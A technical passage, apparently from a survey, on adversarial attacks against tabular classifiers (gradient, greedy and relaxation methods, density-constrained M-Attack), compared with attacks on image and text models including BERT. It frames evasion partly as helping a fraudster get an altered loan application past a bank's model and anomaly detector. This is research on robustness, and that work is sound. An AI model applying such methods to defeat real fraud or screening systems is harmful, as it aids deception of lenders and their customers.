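Smaller combinations are easier to judge. Any two of the ten columns form only 25 cells, with an average of about 1,200 records each, and any three form 125 cells, with about 240 records each. An empty cell in a two-column table is therefore decent evidence that something is wrong with a record that falls in it. Relations that only show up across many columns at once are harder to judge, because the data is too sparse to support many conclusions without assuming some structure.

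### Integer codes, counts and columns full of zeros

Integer codes don't involve a simplex, but the gradient depends on how the categories are numbered. Suppose an applicant starts as a dependant, and the model's loss on him is 0.5 as a dependant, 0.2 if he is single and 0.9 if he is a parent, changing linearly between adjacent codes.

Consider­ing a dependant whose status is coded dependant = 0, single = 1, parent = 2, the loss falls as the code rises from 0. The attack therefore pushes the code below zero, clipping returns it to 0, and the attack never tries "parent", the swap that would raise the loss most. Renumbering the categories as dependant = 0, parent = 1, single = 2 makes the gradient point towards "parent", though nothing about the applicant has changed. Mathov and colleagues call the derivative for an unordered column "arbitrary at best", which seems fair. Their own attack still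 uses consecutive integers, but passes them through a trained embedding network that is meant to give the gradients some meaning.

One-hot encoding, by contrast, discards the order of categories that have one. It makes every level of education equally far from every other, whereas an integer code would keep them in order.

Counts, such as the number of children or existing loans, have a natural order and sensible distances, but they must be whole numbers. A gradient search that ignores this can suggest impossible values. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) use gradient search to find changes that would get a rejected applicant a loan, rather than to attack a model. One suggestion for a German Credit applicant moves "Number of Credits" from 0 to 0.29. When they held that column fixed at 0, the method found another suggestion.

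How much rounding matters depends on the size of one unit relative to the attack's budget. If the number of children has a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of only 0.3 of a child, which rounding cancels. For a count of monthly card transactions with a standard deviation of 100, the same budget allows a change of 30 transactions, so rounding hardly matters. Whole-number columns aren't rare. Mathov and colleagues imposed a whole-number constraint on 11 of the 52 columns in their version of Home Credit, and on 42 of the 126 in a table of intensive-care patients.

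A numerical column with a spike at zero is the easiest of these to overlook, because it looks continuous. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants have no arrears, and the rest owe \$2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of \$1,000. The standard deviation over all applicants is then about \$680, so a small FGSM attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves each applicant's value by about \$68, including the zeros.

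A \$68 shift is negligible for someone who owes \$2,000, but it can move someone who owes nothing from "never in arrears" to "in arrears", which is a change of category even though the column is numeric. If the bank only records arrears above \$100, no real applicant has a recorded value of \$68 either. Under a Mahalanobis distance based on this column's variance, the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to be flagged. Clipping at zero corrects the values that the attack pushes down to −\$68, but not the ones it pushes up. If it pushes everyone up, the share of applicants with exactly zero arrears drops from 90% to none, which would be obvious in a plot of the column.

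### Rounding

The easiest repair is to run a continuous attack and then correct its output. Ballet and colleagues recommend bounding and rounding the changed values to suit each column, so that an age stays positive and a yes-or-no column stays yes or no.

Rounding after every small step undoes each step before the next one starts, so no category ever changes. If the attacker rounds only at the end, the attack follows gradients computed at values between categories, and the rounded record may no longer fool the model. In the example with $L(p) = 4p(1-p)$, rounding gives back A or B, and the model classifies both correctly.

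Mathov and colleagues work around the first problem. Their attack picks the changeable column with the largest gradient, computes a step, projects every column onto its valid values and repeats. It never picks the same column twice, so it doesn't keep making changes that the projection will cancel. They state that the projection ensures that each column's value has positive probability on its own, but not that the whole record does. For example, a record with a birth date after the death date would pass. The embedding network is meant to discourage such records, but they leave to future work how to check whether it does.

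Another version of rounding uses the direction of the change. In text, an attacker can replace a word with the dictionary word that lies most nearly in the direction of the signed gradient. Of the six text attacks that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, this was the only one whose success rate they rated "low". Its random choice of which words to replace may be partly to blame.

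### Searching through real categories

The alternative is to try different categories directly instead of using gradients to choose them. *Attackability characterization of adversarial evasion attack* (2020) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Small tables can still be searched exhaustively. With ten columns of five categories and at most three changes, there are 8,441 candidate records, including the original, and a computer can check all of them. Checking every record becomes infeasible with many columns and more allowed changes.

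Greedy search cuts the work by making one decision at a time. The Greedy Attack of Yang and colleagues has two stages:

1. It replaces each feature in turn with a neutral reference value, records how much the prediction suffers, and keeps the $k$ features that matter most.
2. It goes through those $k$ features one by one, tries every allowed replacement, and keeps the one most likely to cause an error.

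For $d$ features and $w$ possible replacements, this takes about $d + kw$ model calls. Changing five characters reduced the accuracy of a character-level text classifier to the level of guessing. The first stage doesn't carry over directly to tables, however. In text, blank padding can serve as the neutral value, but there is no neutral family status unless the table has a category for "unknown".

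*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a more thorough search that needs no neutral value. In each round, it tries changing each unused column together with any subset of the columns already chosen, then adds the column that most increases the margin, which is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the right one. It stops when the margin reaches zero or the budget runs out.

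The theory behind this kind of search is a bit unsettled. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues present greedy exploration as an efficient way to certify robustness for any classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. Orsini and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, later wrote that the earlier proofs of optimality covered only classifiers with non-negative parameters, a restriction they considered unrealistic.

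Either way, the proofs concern finding the record with the highest loss, which may be the wrong record to look for. Suppose the bank's model adds up points. Compared with a single tenant, an applicant gets 0.5 more points for being a dependant or 0.3 for being a parent, and 0.8 more for owning a home or 0.2 for living with family. Our single tenant needs 1.0 more points to get her loan.

A greedy search first changes her housing to "owns", which adds 0.8 points. It then compares "parent", which would bring the total to 1.1, with "dependant", which would bring it to 1.3, and picks "dependant". A parent who owns a home would have got the loan and is the most common kind of applicant. The search chose the impossible record, a dependant who owns a home, because it scores higher, and an exhaustive search for the highest score would do the same. If she had needed 1.2 points, the impossible record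 would have been the only successful attack, and the bank's model would look vulnerable to applications that cannot exist.

In AdvCat, the search lacks information about the data partly by design. To protect privacy, the model's owner removes the meaning of the columns and replaces the categories with index numbers before handing over the test records. With only "column 3, value 1" to work from, the search can't take into account that dependants don't own homes. Orsini and colleagues do allow users to add rules for a particular field, which would help where someone has written the rule down.

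### Relaxing categories into probabilities

Searches slow down as the number of columns and categories grows, and they handle one record at a time. Relaxation makes gradients usable again by letting the attacker change the probability of each category, which is continuous, instead of the category itself.

PCAA, the probabilistic attack of Xu and colleagues, keeps a list of probabilities $\pi_i$ for each column $i$. It searches for the probabilities that give randomly drawn records the highest average loss, while limiting how many of those records differ from the original in too many columns. This formulation does not reward half-categories. In the example with $L(p)=4p(1-p)$, a random draw gives either A or B, both with zero loss, so the average loss is zero for every $p$.

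The difficulty is that drawing a category is a jump, and a jump has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax method smooths it. First, it adds random noise $g_j$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability. Picking the category with the largest total is then exactly equivalent to drawing from $\pi_i$. Second, it replaces "pick the largest" with a soft version:

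$$x'_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_{ij} + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big((\log \pi_{il} + g_l)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the choice is. Suppose dependant, single and parent have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the noise for each is 0.2, 0.1 and 1.5. Parent has the largest sum of log-probability and noise. At $\tau = 1$ the block is (0.11, 0.26, 0.63), and at $\tau = 0.1$ the entry for parent is above 0.999.

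The formula always gives a mixture of categories, so the network still computes its loss on half-categories. At a high temperature, the attack can be misled by the same bump between A and B that misled PGD. At a low temperature, the blocks are close to real categories, but the gradient is close to zero for most draws and very large for a few. PCAA averages over several draws to steady the gradient, and after optimisation it draws whole categories from the final probabilities.

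The limit on how many columns can change must also be relaxed, because a count has no gradient. PCAA adds up $-\log(1-q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the probability that column $i$ changes. When these probabilities are small, the sum is close to the expected number of changes. But a column with a 90% chance of changing counts as 2.3 changes, and one that is certain to change counts as infinitely many. The penalty therefore favours moderate probabilities across several columns.

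The amount of computation PCAA needs doesn't depend on the number of categories or the size of the budget, but whether it needs less than greedy search depends on the table. For ten columns of five categories and five changes, the greedy method that Xu and colleagues compare it with needs roughly 75 model calls, while a relaxation with 100 steps and ten draws per step needs 1,000. In the M-Attack experiments, which used the same sort of relaxation, a combination of PGD and greedy search was the fastest method. The better reasons to use relaxation are the strength of the attacks it finds and its ability to process records in batches.

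PCAA draws each column independently. This doesn't assume that the columns of the real data are independent, and the attack can still put all its probability on one sensible record. But nothing in its objective accounts for the joint distribution or favours such a record. Suppose the attack has found that dependants living with family and parents who own homes both fool the model, and it gives equal probability to the two statuses and to the two kinds of housing. A quarter of its draws will be dependants who own homes and another quarter will be parents living with family, though these two combinations together make up 1% of the bank's applications.

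The Gumbel Attack of Yang and colleagues has a similar gap. It trains one network to choose which features to change and another to choose the replacements, so attacking a new record takes very few calls to the model. The second network takes the original record as input but picks each replacement independently of the others.

### Tree models

The usual models for tables like the bank's are decision trees and the random forests and boosted ensembles built from them, not neural networks. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether age is above 30, and returns the same output for every record with the same results. The gradient of that output is therefore zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined. FGSM changes each value according to the sign of its gradient, so when the gradient is zero it leaves the record unchanged.

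One way round this is a surrogate, a differentiable model trained to do the same task. The attacker runs the gradient attack on the surrogate and then submits the result to the tree model. Mathov and colleagues did this on three tables, with 500 records from each. On the surrogate itself, the attack succeeded between 94% and 99.8% of the time. These are the shares of its adversarial records that also fooled each target:

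| Table | Boosted trees | Random forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 38% | 36% | 38% |
| Intensive care | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Airbnb prices | 14% | 19% | 21% |

They describe these rates as high. The rates rose when the attack chose columns by their importance to the tree model instead of by the surrogate's gradient, reaching 61% for the single tree on the intensive-care table, but in every other case most of the records still failed. Records made with a surrogate have all the faults of the gradient used to make them, and their success rate is well below the original.

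An attack can instead search over category swaps, which requires only the model's predictions and so works on any model, including trees. But if a tree's prediction changes only when family status and housing both change, neither swap helps on its own, and a greedy search can stall before making either one.

A tree trained on one-hot columns typically splits on whether an entry is above 0.5, so the half-category block (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) counts as both a dependant and a parent. This does limited harm in a single tree, because every leaf (end point) was built from at least one real training record. But a boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Some may add the points for a dependant while others add the points for a parent, and the total can be a score that no real applicant could get.

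## How attacks on images and text differ

Image attacks avoid most of the problems that categories cause, because a value halfway between two shades of grey is just another shade, whereas a family status of (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) matches no real category. Text is closer to a table because words are categories too, but people who attack text have tools that aren't available for most tables.

### Pixels and rounding

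A colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. All the values have the same unit and range, so a budget $\varepsilon$ allows the same size of change in each one. In the loan table, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ allowed a change of five years in the age column and half a category in the family status column.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use it too. It amounts to eight levels out of 256, so a brightness of 120 can become any whole number from 112 to 128. FGSM moves it by exactly eight levels, and the result needs no rounding. PGD may stop between levels, say at 126.4, and rounding then gives 126. The error is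 at most half a level, a sixteenth of the budget. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, a full-budget attack changes the score by

$$\frac{8}{255}\sum_i |w_i|, \qquad\text{and rounding can take back at most}\qquad \frac{0.5}{255}\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The real loss is usually much smaller, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values and their rounding errors mostly cancel.

On the one-hot family status, by contrast, rounding would completely undo an attack with this budget.

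According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, $\ell_p$ limits work for images because a person looking at the attacked photograph still sees the same picture. They point out that switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one column in a table, but the bank may then be right to refuse the loan.

A clerk who sees only an altered record can check whether it is plausible, but can't know that an income of \$41,000 used to be \$40,000. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) say in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tables, that people can easily spot any changed value in a table, but this is true only of people who have the original record.

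An image can look the same as the original and still be off-distribution. In EMNIST, a standard set of handwritten characters, certain background pixels are always the same colour. An attack that changes one of them even slightly produces an image with zero probability. The total-debt column had the same problem.

### Whether attacked images leave the data manifold

Researchers have argued for years about whether image attacks leave the data manifold, and whether that is why they work. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) gives an intuition for why attacks would leave it. Moving along the manifold can turn an image of one class into an image of another, so a change that alters nothing meaningful must point away from the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) traces the off-manifold view to Tanay and Griffin, who analysed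 linear models in 2016, and to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, who argued in 2018 that the large number of off-manifold directions strongly affects vulnerability. It also notes that the experiments in this line of work used synthetic data and small datasets.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran the best-known experiment, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They made images with a known manifold by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a network with a version of PGD, using a budget of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. For each attacked image, they searched for the nearest image that the same letter and font could produce. It was almost always the original, which means the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold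 around each image by the flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours.

Random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. A 28-by-28 image has 784 values, and a random direction in 784 dimensions has on average 94% of its squared length outside any given 50-dimensional subspace. So the experiment is good evidence that attacked images leave the manifold, but not that the gradient has any special tendency to point off it. This effect is weaker in tables with few columns. If the only columns are age and years in work, a random direction has on average half its squared length along the band.

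Stutz and colleagues next searched on the manifold itself. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The attack changes the list instead of the pixels, an approach that some attacks on tables later borrowed:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L(\theta,\ \text{dec}(z+\zeta),\ y).$$

For the letters, the decoder was the program that had generated them. For the other datasets, they trained a separate generative network for each class, so that a changed 5 would remain a 5. They found adversarial images this way, but these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. The changes looked like natural variation, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

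Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but it hardly changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, except when the network had trained on attacked images. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on images that the data could have contained. The relationship was clear for the letters and EMNIST but weaker for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the generated images weren't close enough to real errors. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, most of the on-manifold images were not very realistic.

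*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) supports much the same view with a classifier trained on 66 million synthetic images. Ordinary attacks still fooled the classifier, and because the images came from a controlled process, the attacked ones were known for certain to be off the manifold. Restricting the search to the manifold, or adding small perturbations to the training data, made the attack over 90% less effective. The images that remained vulnerable were also harder for people to classify. According to the paper, it is still debated whether attacks on natural images leave the manifold.

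Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They compared ordinary PGD with PGD on the input of a generative model and reported that the on-manifold attacks were stronger. These are the accuracies that the attacked networks kept, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Standard network, ordinary PGD | Standard network, on-manifold PGD | Network trained against PGD, ordinary PGD | Network trained against PGD, on-manifold PGD |
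|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

For standard networks, the claim holds only on CIFAR-10. The large gaps are in networks already trained against ordinary PGD, where one would expect a different attack to do better. The two budgets aren't comparable, because one limits changes to pixels and the other changes to the generator's input. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images can be far from the originals.

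Their second test is fairer because it uses the same pixel budget throughout. On CIFAR-10, they restricted the attack to the 500 directions in which a class varies most, and a standard network's accuracy fell to 12%. With the 500 directions of least variation, it fell to 22%. But 500 directions are a very loose approximation of the manifold, since Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class have only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure.

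Recent work hasn't settled whether attacks on images push them off-distribution. *GeoDetect* (2026) studies the vectors inside models that combine images and language, instead of the pixels. Attacked images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use, much like a loan record that has moved across the band. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained autoencoder, which has learned the distribution of normal images, to pull attacked images back toward that distribution. It reports better robustness than earlier methods. *NatADiff* (2025) is closer to the on-manifold side. It steers an image generator toward the region where two classes meet, and likens the results to ordinary test errors, in which a classifier relies on misleading context.

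Salvatore and colleagues estimate how much of the space of possible images a network confidently classifies as a cat. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network assigns "cat" a probability above 90%, and measure how many dimensions the resulting images vary in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions. This region is so large that nearly every image is close to one the network classifies as a cat, and most of those "cats" look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, but even the most robust network's region had about 250 dimensions.

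That first figure is partly due to the method. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident, so the images are still mostly noise when the region of high confidence is nearby. They also write that researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and that leaving the manifold "can't be the full explanation" because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it.

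Ordinary image attacks seem to leave the data manifold wherever researchers have been able to check, but researchers still disagree about how much of the attacks' success comes from leaving it. They could define a useful image attack without settling this, because a person recognises the picture whether or not it is on the manifold.

### Swapping characters with a gradient

The input to a text classifier is a sequence of tokens, which can be characters, words or pieces of words. Each token comes from a fixed list, so a one-hot encoded text is a long table row whose categorical columns all share the same categories.

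Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to attack text without ever writing half a character. If the character at position $i$ is $a$, the estimated change in the loss from replacing it with $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass give all these slopes at once. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the slopes are enough to rank 13,800 possible swaps. The attack makes the highest-ranked swap in full and then recomputes the gradient. The estimated effect of a swap can be wrong, as it can for the categories in a table. HotFlip reduces the effect of these errors with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising sequences of swaps instead of only one.

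The attack succeeded 98% of the time on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics. It could change up to 10% of the characters but needed only about 4% on average. In one story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately produced unlikely English, such as "mooP" for "mood". They allowed a change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, because a different real word might change the meaning. Human readers coped well with these misspellings, with median accuracy falling only from 87.5% on clean stories to 85.7% on attacked ones. A reader can mentally correct the misspelling, but a bank clerk who suspects that an age is wrong usually can't tell from the record what it should be.

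Whole words are harder to swap without changing a text's meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review, for example, reverses what it says. For a word-level classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". With those restrictions and at most two swaps, they produced only 41 adversarial reviews, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. They attribute the low number to the strict restrictions, though it isn't directly comparable with the 98% because the classifier and the data were different.

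### Adding likelihood to the attack

An attacker can choose better word swaps with the help of a language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes an attack by Alzantot and colleagues that looked up a word's nearest neighbours and used a language model to keep those that fitted the surrounding text.

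Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, put the language model into the objective itself. Their attack searches for a table of probabilities $\Theta$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. It makes the draws differentiable with the same Gumbel-softmax relaxation as PCAA. It then minimises

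$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x')\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(x') \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,x').$$

The first term is small when the classifier is wrong by a set margin. The third, $\rho$, is small when a language model represents the tokens of the two texts similarly in context. The middle one is the fluency term,

$$\text{NLL}(x') = -\sum_i \log p(x'_i \mid x'_1,\dots,x'_{i-1}) = -\log p(x').$$

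One text attack includes a term that penalises tokens that don't go together, even though it still draws each token independently. FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and PCAA have no such term.

After the search, the attacker draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. Against BERT, a widely used language model, this attack cut accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. Accuracy fell below 10% in almost all the tests on three models.

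When Guo and colleagues attack a news story about Turkey and the European Union without the fluency term, the altered text contains phrases such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the term, which uses a language model to keep the text readable, every word is real, but the story is no longer true, because it now has the "eurozone Union" opening accession talks with Barcelona.

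Some of the successful attacks may not make the classifier wrong. In one task, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first says that pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria values "where available", and the second says that there is no assigned value for the maximum concentration. The attack changes "no" to "varying", and the prediction changes from contradiction to entailment, which could well be the right answer for the new sentence.

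Text can also be encoded invalidly. An attack might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits the typed word "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the classifier never receives the chosen tokens. This affected about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues dealt with it by converting each result to plain text and back to tokens before testing it. The closest equivalent for a table would be to write the attacked vector out as a loan application and encode that again, which would expose every half-category.

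### What text has and most tables lack

The biggest advantage of attacks on text is the language model. For their attacks on BERT, Guo and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia text and used it for news stories, business reviews and film reviews alike, because English grammar is the same in all of them. An attacker can learn nothing about intensive-care patients from a density model of German Credit. Pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN, now exist, but they still need rows from the target table to learn how its columns are related.

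Text also has many near-synonyms, so an attacker can replace "film" with "movie" and barely change the meaning. In a table, a family status column has no near-synonym for "single". Some columns, such as job titles or merchant categories, have values that are closer in meaning, but someone has to work out which ones are interchangeable, and the answer for one table rarely applies to another.

The third advantage of images and text is that people can usually judge the correct label themselves. Ebrahimi and colleagues paid crowd workers to sort news stories by topic, and almost anyone can tell whether a photograph still shows a cat. In a loan table, the label is whether the applicant will repay, and even an expert can't tell that from the application. So when an attack on a record changes the model's prediction, it may be impossible to tell whether the model has made a mistake.

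Tables are also less uniform than images and text. A single loan table may contain skewed incomes, unordered employment types and blanks where an applicant has had no earlier loans. An attacker can edit any pixel in an image file, but some features in a table can't change, such as a patient's blood group. The columns of a table can also be shuffled without losing information, whereas neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in any photograph and neighbouring words follow the same grammar in any English text. For each table, an attacker has to learn from the data or from an expert how the columns are related, for example that total debt is the sum of two others.

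| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Brightness, on one scale for all pixels | Tokens from one shared vocabulary | Different from column to column |
| Judging similarity | A small $\ell_p$ change usually looks the same, and anyone can check | Edit counts and embeddings help, and readers can judge the meaning | No general measure, and even experts may not know the true label |
| Discreteness | 256 ordered levels, so rounding does little harm | Unordered tokens, so every change is a whole swap | A mixture of continuous values, whole numbers and unordered categories |
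| Dependence between parts | Strongest between neighbours, and similar across photographs | Grammar and context, largely shared across texts | Specific to the dataset, and sometimes exact |
| Density model | Generative models that approximate the data, less well for complex images | General language models | Usually a new model for each table |

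## The view that attacks should stay where the data is dense

An altered loan application helps a fraudster only if the bank accepts the model's decision on it. A clerk who notices that an 18-year-old has ticked "parent" can refuse to run the application through the model. An anomaly detector, a program that learns from the bank's past applications and flags unusual ones, can refuse it automatically, even if the bank doesn't know how the attack works. Xu and colleagues conclude that an attacker should produce records close to the distribution of the clean data.

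Requiring attacks to stay where the data is dense also excludes more unrealistic records than any list of rules. If every real record obeys some rule, records that break it have zero probability, so an attack that stays within the support obeys the rule even if nobody has written it down. At the invented bank, an attacker who knew the joint distribution would avoid the dependant who owns a home and the 27-year-old with thirteen years in work, although neither breaks a rule.

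The proposal adds one condition to the usual attack:

$$\max_\delta\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\quad p(x+\delta)\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest density a record may have. Nobody knows $p$ for a real table, so each method replaces it with something that can be estimated from data. Most of the objections are about these replacements.

### Shaping the budget with the covariance

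The simplest replacement is the covariance matrix. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied a model that learns the mean and covariance of its data, and traced its vulnerability to a mismatch between the $\ell_2$ norm and the Mahalanobis distance. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, remove the mismatch by building the covariance into the budget:

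$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad \Omega^\top\Omega=\Sigma^{-1}.$$

With $p=2$, the left side is the Mahalanobis length of the change, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. At the invented bank, age and years in work have a correlation of 0.95. With a budget of $\varepsilon=1$, an attack can raise both columns by up to 9.9 years each, but it can raise one and lower the other by only 1.6 years each.

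The attack is PGD with a different projection. Each round adds a step along the gradient to the total change $\delta$ and computes $\|\Omega\delta\|_p$. If this norm exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attack multiplies $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\|\Omega\delta\|_p$.

This makes the change smaller but leaves its direction the same. Suppose the model's loss is a linear function of age alone. The gradient then points along the age axis, and the attack ends with an applicant who is 3.1 years older but has worked no longer. Within the same budget, the attack could have added 10 years to her age and 9.5 years to her time in work, which would have raised the loss about three times as much and kept her in the band where the data is dense.

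Erdemir and colleagues try the covariance of legitimate accounts alone as well as that of all accounts, because a spammer who gets past a filter looks like an ordinary user. On Twitter data, the average squared Mahalanobis length of the changes was 2.1 with an ordinary budget and 1.28 with one shaped by the legitimate accounts. This is weak evidence of realism, because the shaped budget itself limits Mahalanobis length.

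Their theorem links the budget to density. If the data is bell-shaped, then

$$\log\gamma = C-\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is their measure of consistency and $C$ depends only on the covariance. A smaller Mahalanobis length therefore means a higher $\gamma$. But $\gamma$ is the density of the change $\delta$, not of the altered record $x+\delta$, and the two can come apart, as M-Attack will show below.

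The most common objection is that a covariance matrix records only linear relations between pairs of columns. Suppose income at the bank rises until the age of 50 and falls just as steeply afterwards, so that its correlation with age is zero. The budget then treats the two columns as unrelated, and a large rise in income uses no more of it for a 25-year-old than for a 45-year-old. A covariance matrix can also miss relations among three columns. Suppose an online shop serves two countries and records the billing country, the delivery country and whether they match. If both countries are equally common and customers choose them independently, every pair of these columns has a covariance of zero, even though any two determine the third.

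If the data follows a multivariate normal distribution, the covariance captures every dependence and the objection fails. Erdemir and colleagues state that their consistency analysis assumes such data, but loan tables seldom fit that assumption. On German Credit, they dropped the unordered categorical columns and treated the remaining 12 of 20 columns as continuous, which leaves out much of what makes a loan record hard to attack realistically.

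### Distances between categories

Ballet and colleagues had acknowledged that gradient methods like theirs "show limits" on discrete features. In *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets*, Nandy, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) apply non-uniform perturbation budgets to tables whose features are all discrete. They measure distance with learned embeddings, which can place a doctorate closer to a master's degree than to no schooling, unlike one-hot encoding.

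They then treat the attack as choosing a set of features, some more important than others. Each feature is either in the set or out of it, so the problem is discrete. Their DNA (Discrete Non-uniform Approximation) attack relaxes it into a continuous problem that approximate gradient descent can solve. They tested the attack on two large e-commerce datasets in which one class heavily outnumbers the other.

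This solves a different problem than the covariance does. A distance between two categories in the same column can make "single" closer to "parent" than to "dependant", but it contains no information about the applicant's age. To penalise an 18-year-old parent, an attack needs a measure that covers both columns at once.

### M-Attack and the mixed Mahalanobis distance

M-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, supplies such a measure. It works on numerical and categorical columns together under three limits: an $\ell_1$ budget for the numerical columns, a maximum number of changed categories, and a limit on a Mahalanobis distance that covers both kinds of column. It turns the last limit into a penalty and maximises

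$$L(F(x'_{\text{num}},x'_{\text{cat}}),y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{D}(x',x),$$

where $F$ is the model under attack and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the categories, it uses the same kind of relaxation as PCAA, which searches over the probability of each category. The attack runs as follows:

1. It starts from the clean record, with all the probability on the record's own categories.
2. It changes the numerical column with the steepest slope, which is the most efficient step under an $\ell_1$ limit.
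3. It moves the category probabilities along their gradient.
4. It projects the numerical changes back into their budget and the probabilities back to valid values, then returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it draws whole categories several times and keeps the draw with the highest objective.

The penalty makes related columns change together. If step 2 raises age alone, the gradient of the penalty pulls age back down and pushes years in work up. Xu and colleagues compared M-Attack with methods that use the same penalty but change the numerical columns before the categorical ones. At similar Mahalanobis distances, M-Attack reached a higher average loss. They attribute this to updating both kinds of column at once.

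To build the covariance matrix, M-Attack one-hot encodes the categories. For a numerical column $i$ and a category $j$, the entry is

$$\Sigma_{ij}=\frac{N_1N_0}{N(N-1)}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_0),$$

where $N_1$ of the $N$ records belong to the category, $N_0$ don't, and $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the two groups' averages in column $i$. If parents are older than other applicants, the entry for age and "parent" is positive. For two categories, the entry is

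$$\Sigma_{ij}=\frac{N_{11}N_{00}-N_{10}N_{01}}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N_{11}$ counts the records in both categories, $N_{00}$ those in neither, and $N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$ those in only one. The paper prints both entries with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own general formula for the matrix. The versions here follow the general formula.

With 1,000 applications at the invented bank, the entry for "dependant" and "owns" is $(0\times430-150\times420)/999{,}000$, or about −0.063. Here is what the resulting distance charges for turning our single tenant into someone else, if it keeps every direction in which family status and housing vary:

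| New combination | Share of the bank's applications | Penalty distance $\mathcal{D}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent who owns | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| Dependant living with family | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Dependant who rents | 0.01 | 24.9 |
| Parent living with family | 0.01 | 28.4 |
| Dependant who owns | 0.00 | 30.6 |

$\mathcal{D}$ puts the combinations in the right order, and this fixes the points example, where greedy search chose the dependant who owns a home (1.3 points) over the parent who owns one (1.1). If the attack maximises points minus $\lambda\mathcal{D}$, any $\lambda$ between 0.009 and 0.15 makes it choose the parent. But $\mathcal{D}$ is only slightly higher for the impossible combination than for one that the bank does receive (30.6 against 28.4), so no sensible limit on $\mathcal{D}$ would reliably separate them.

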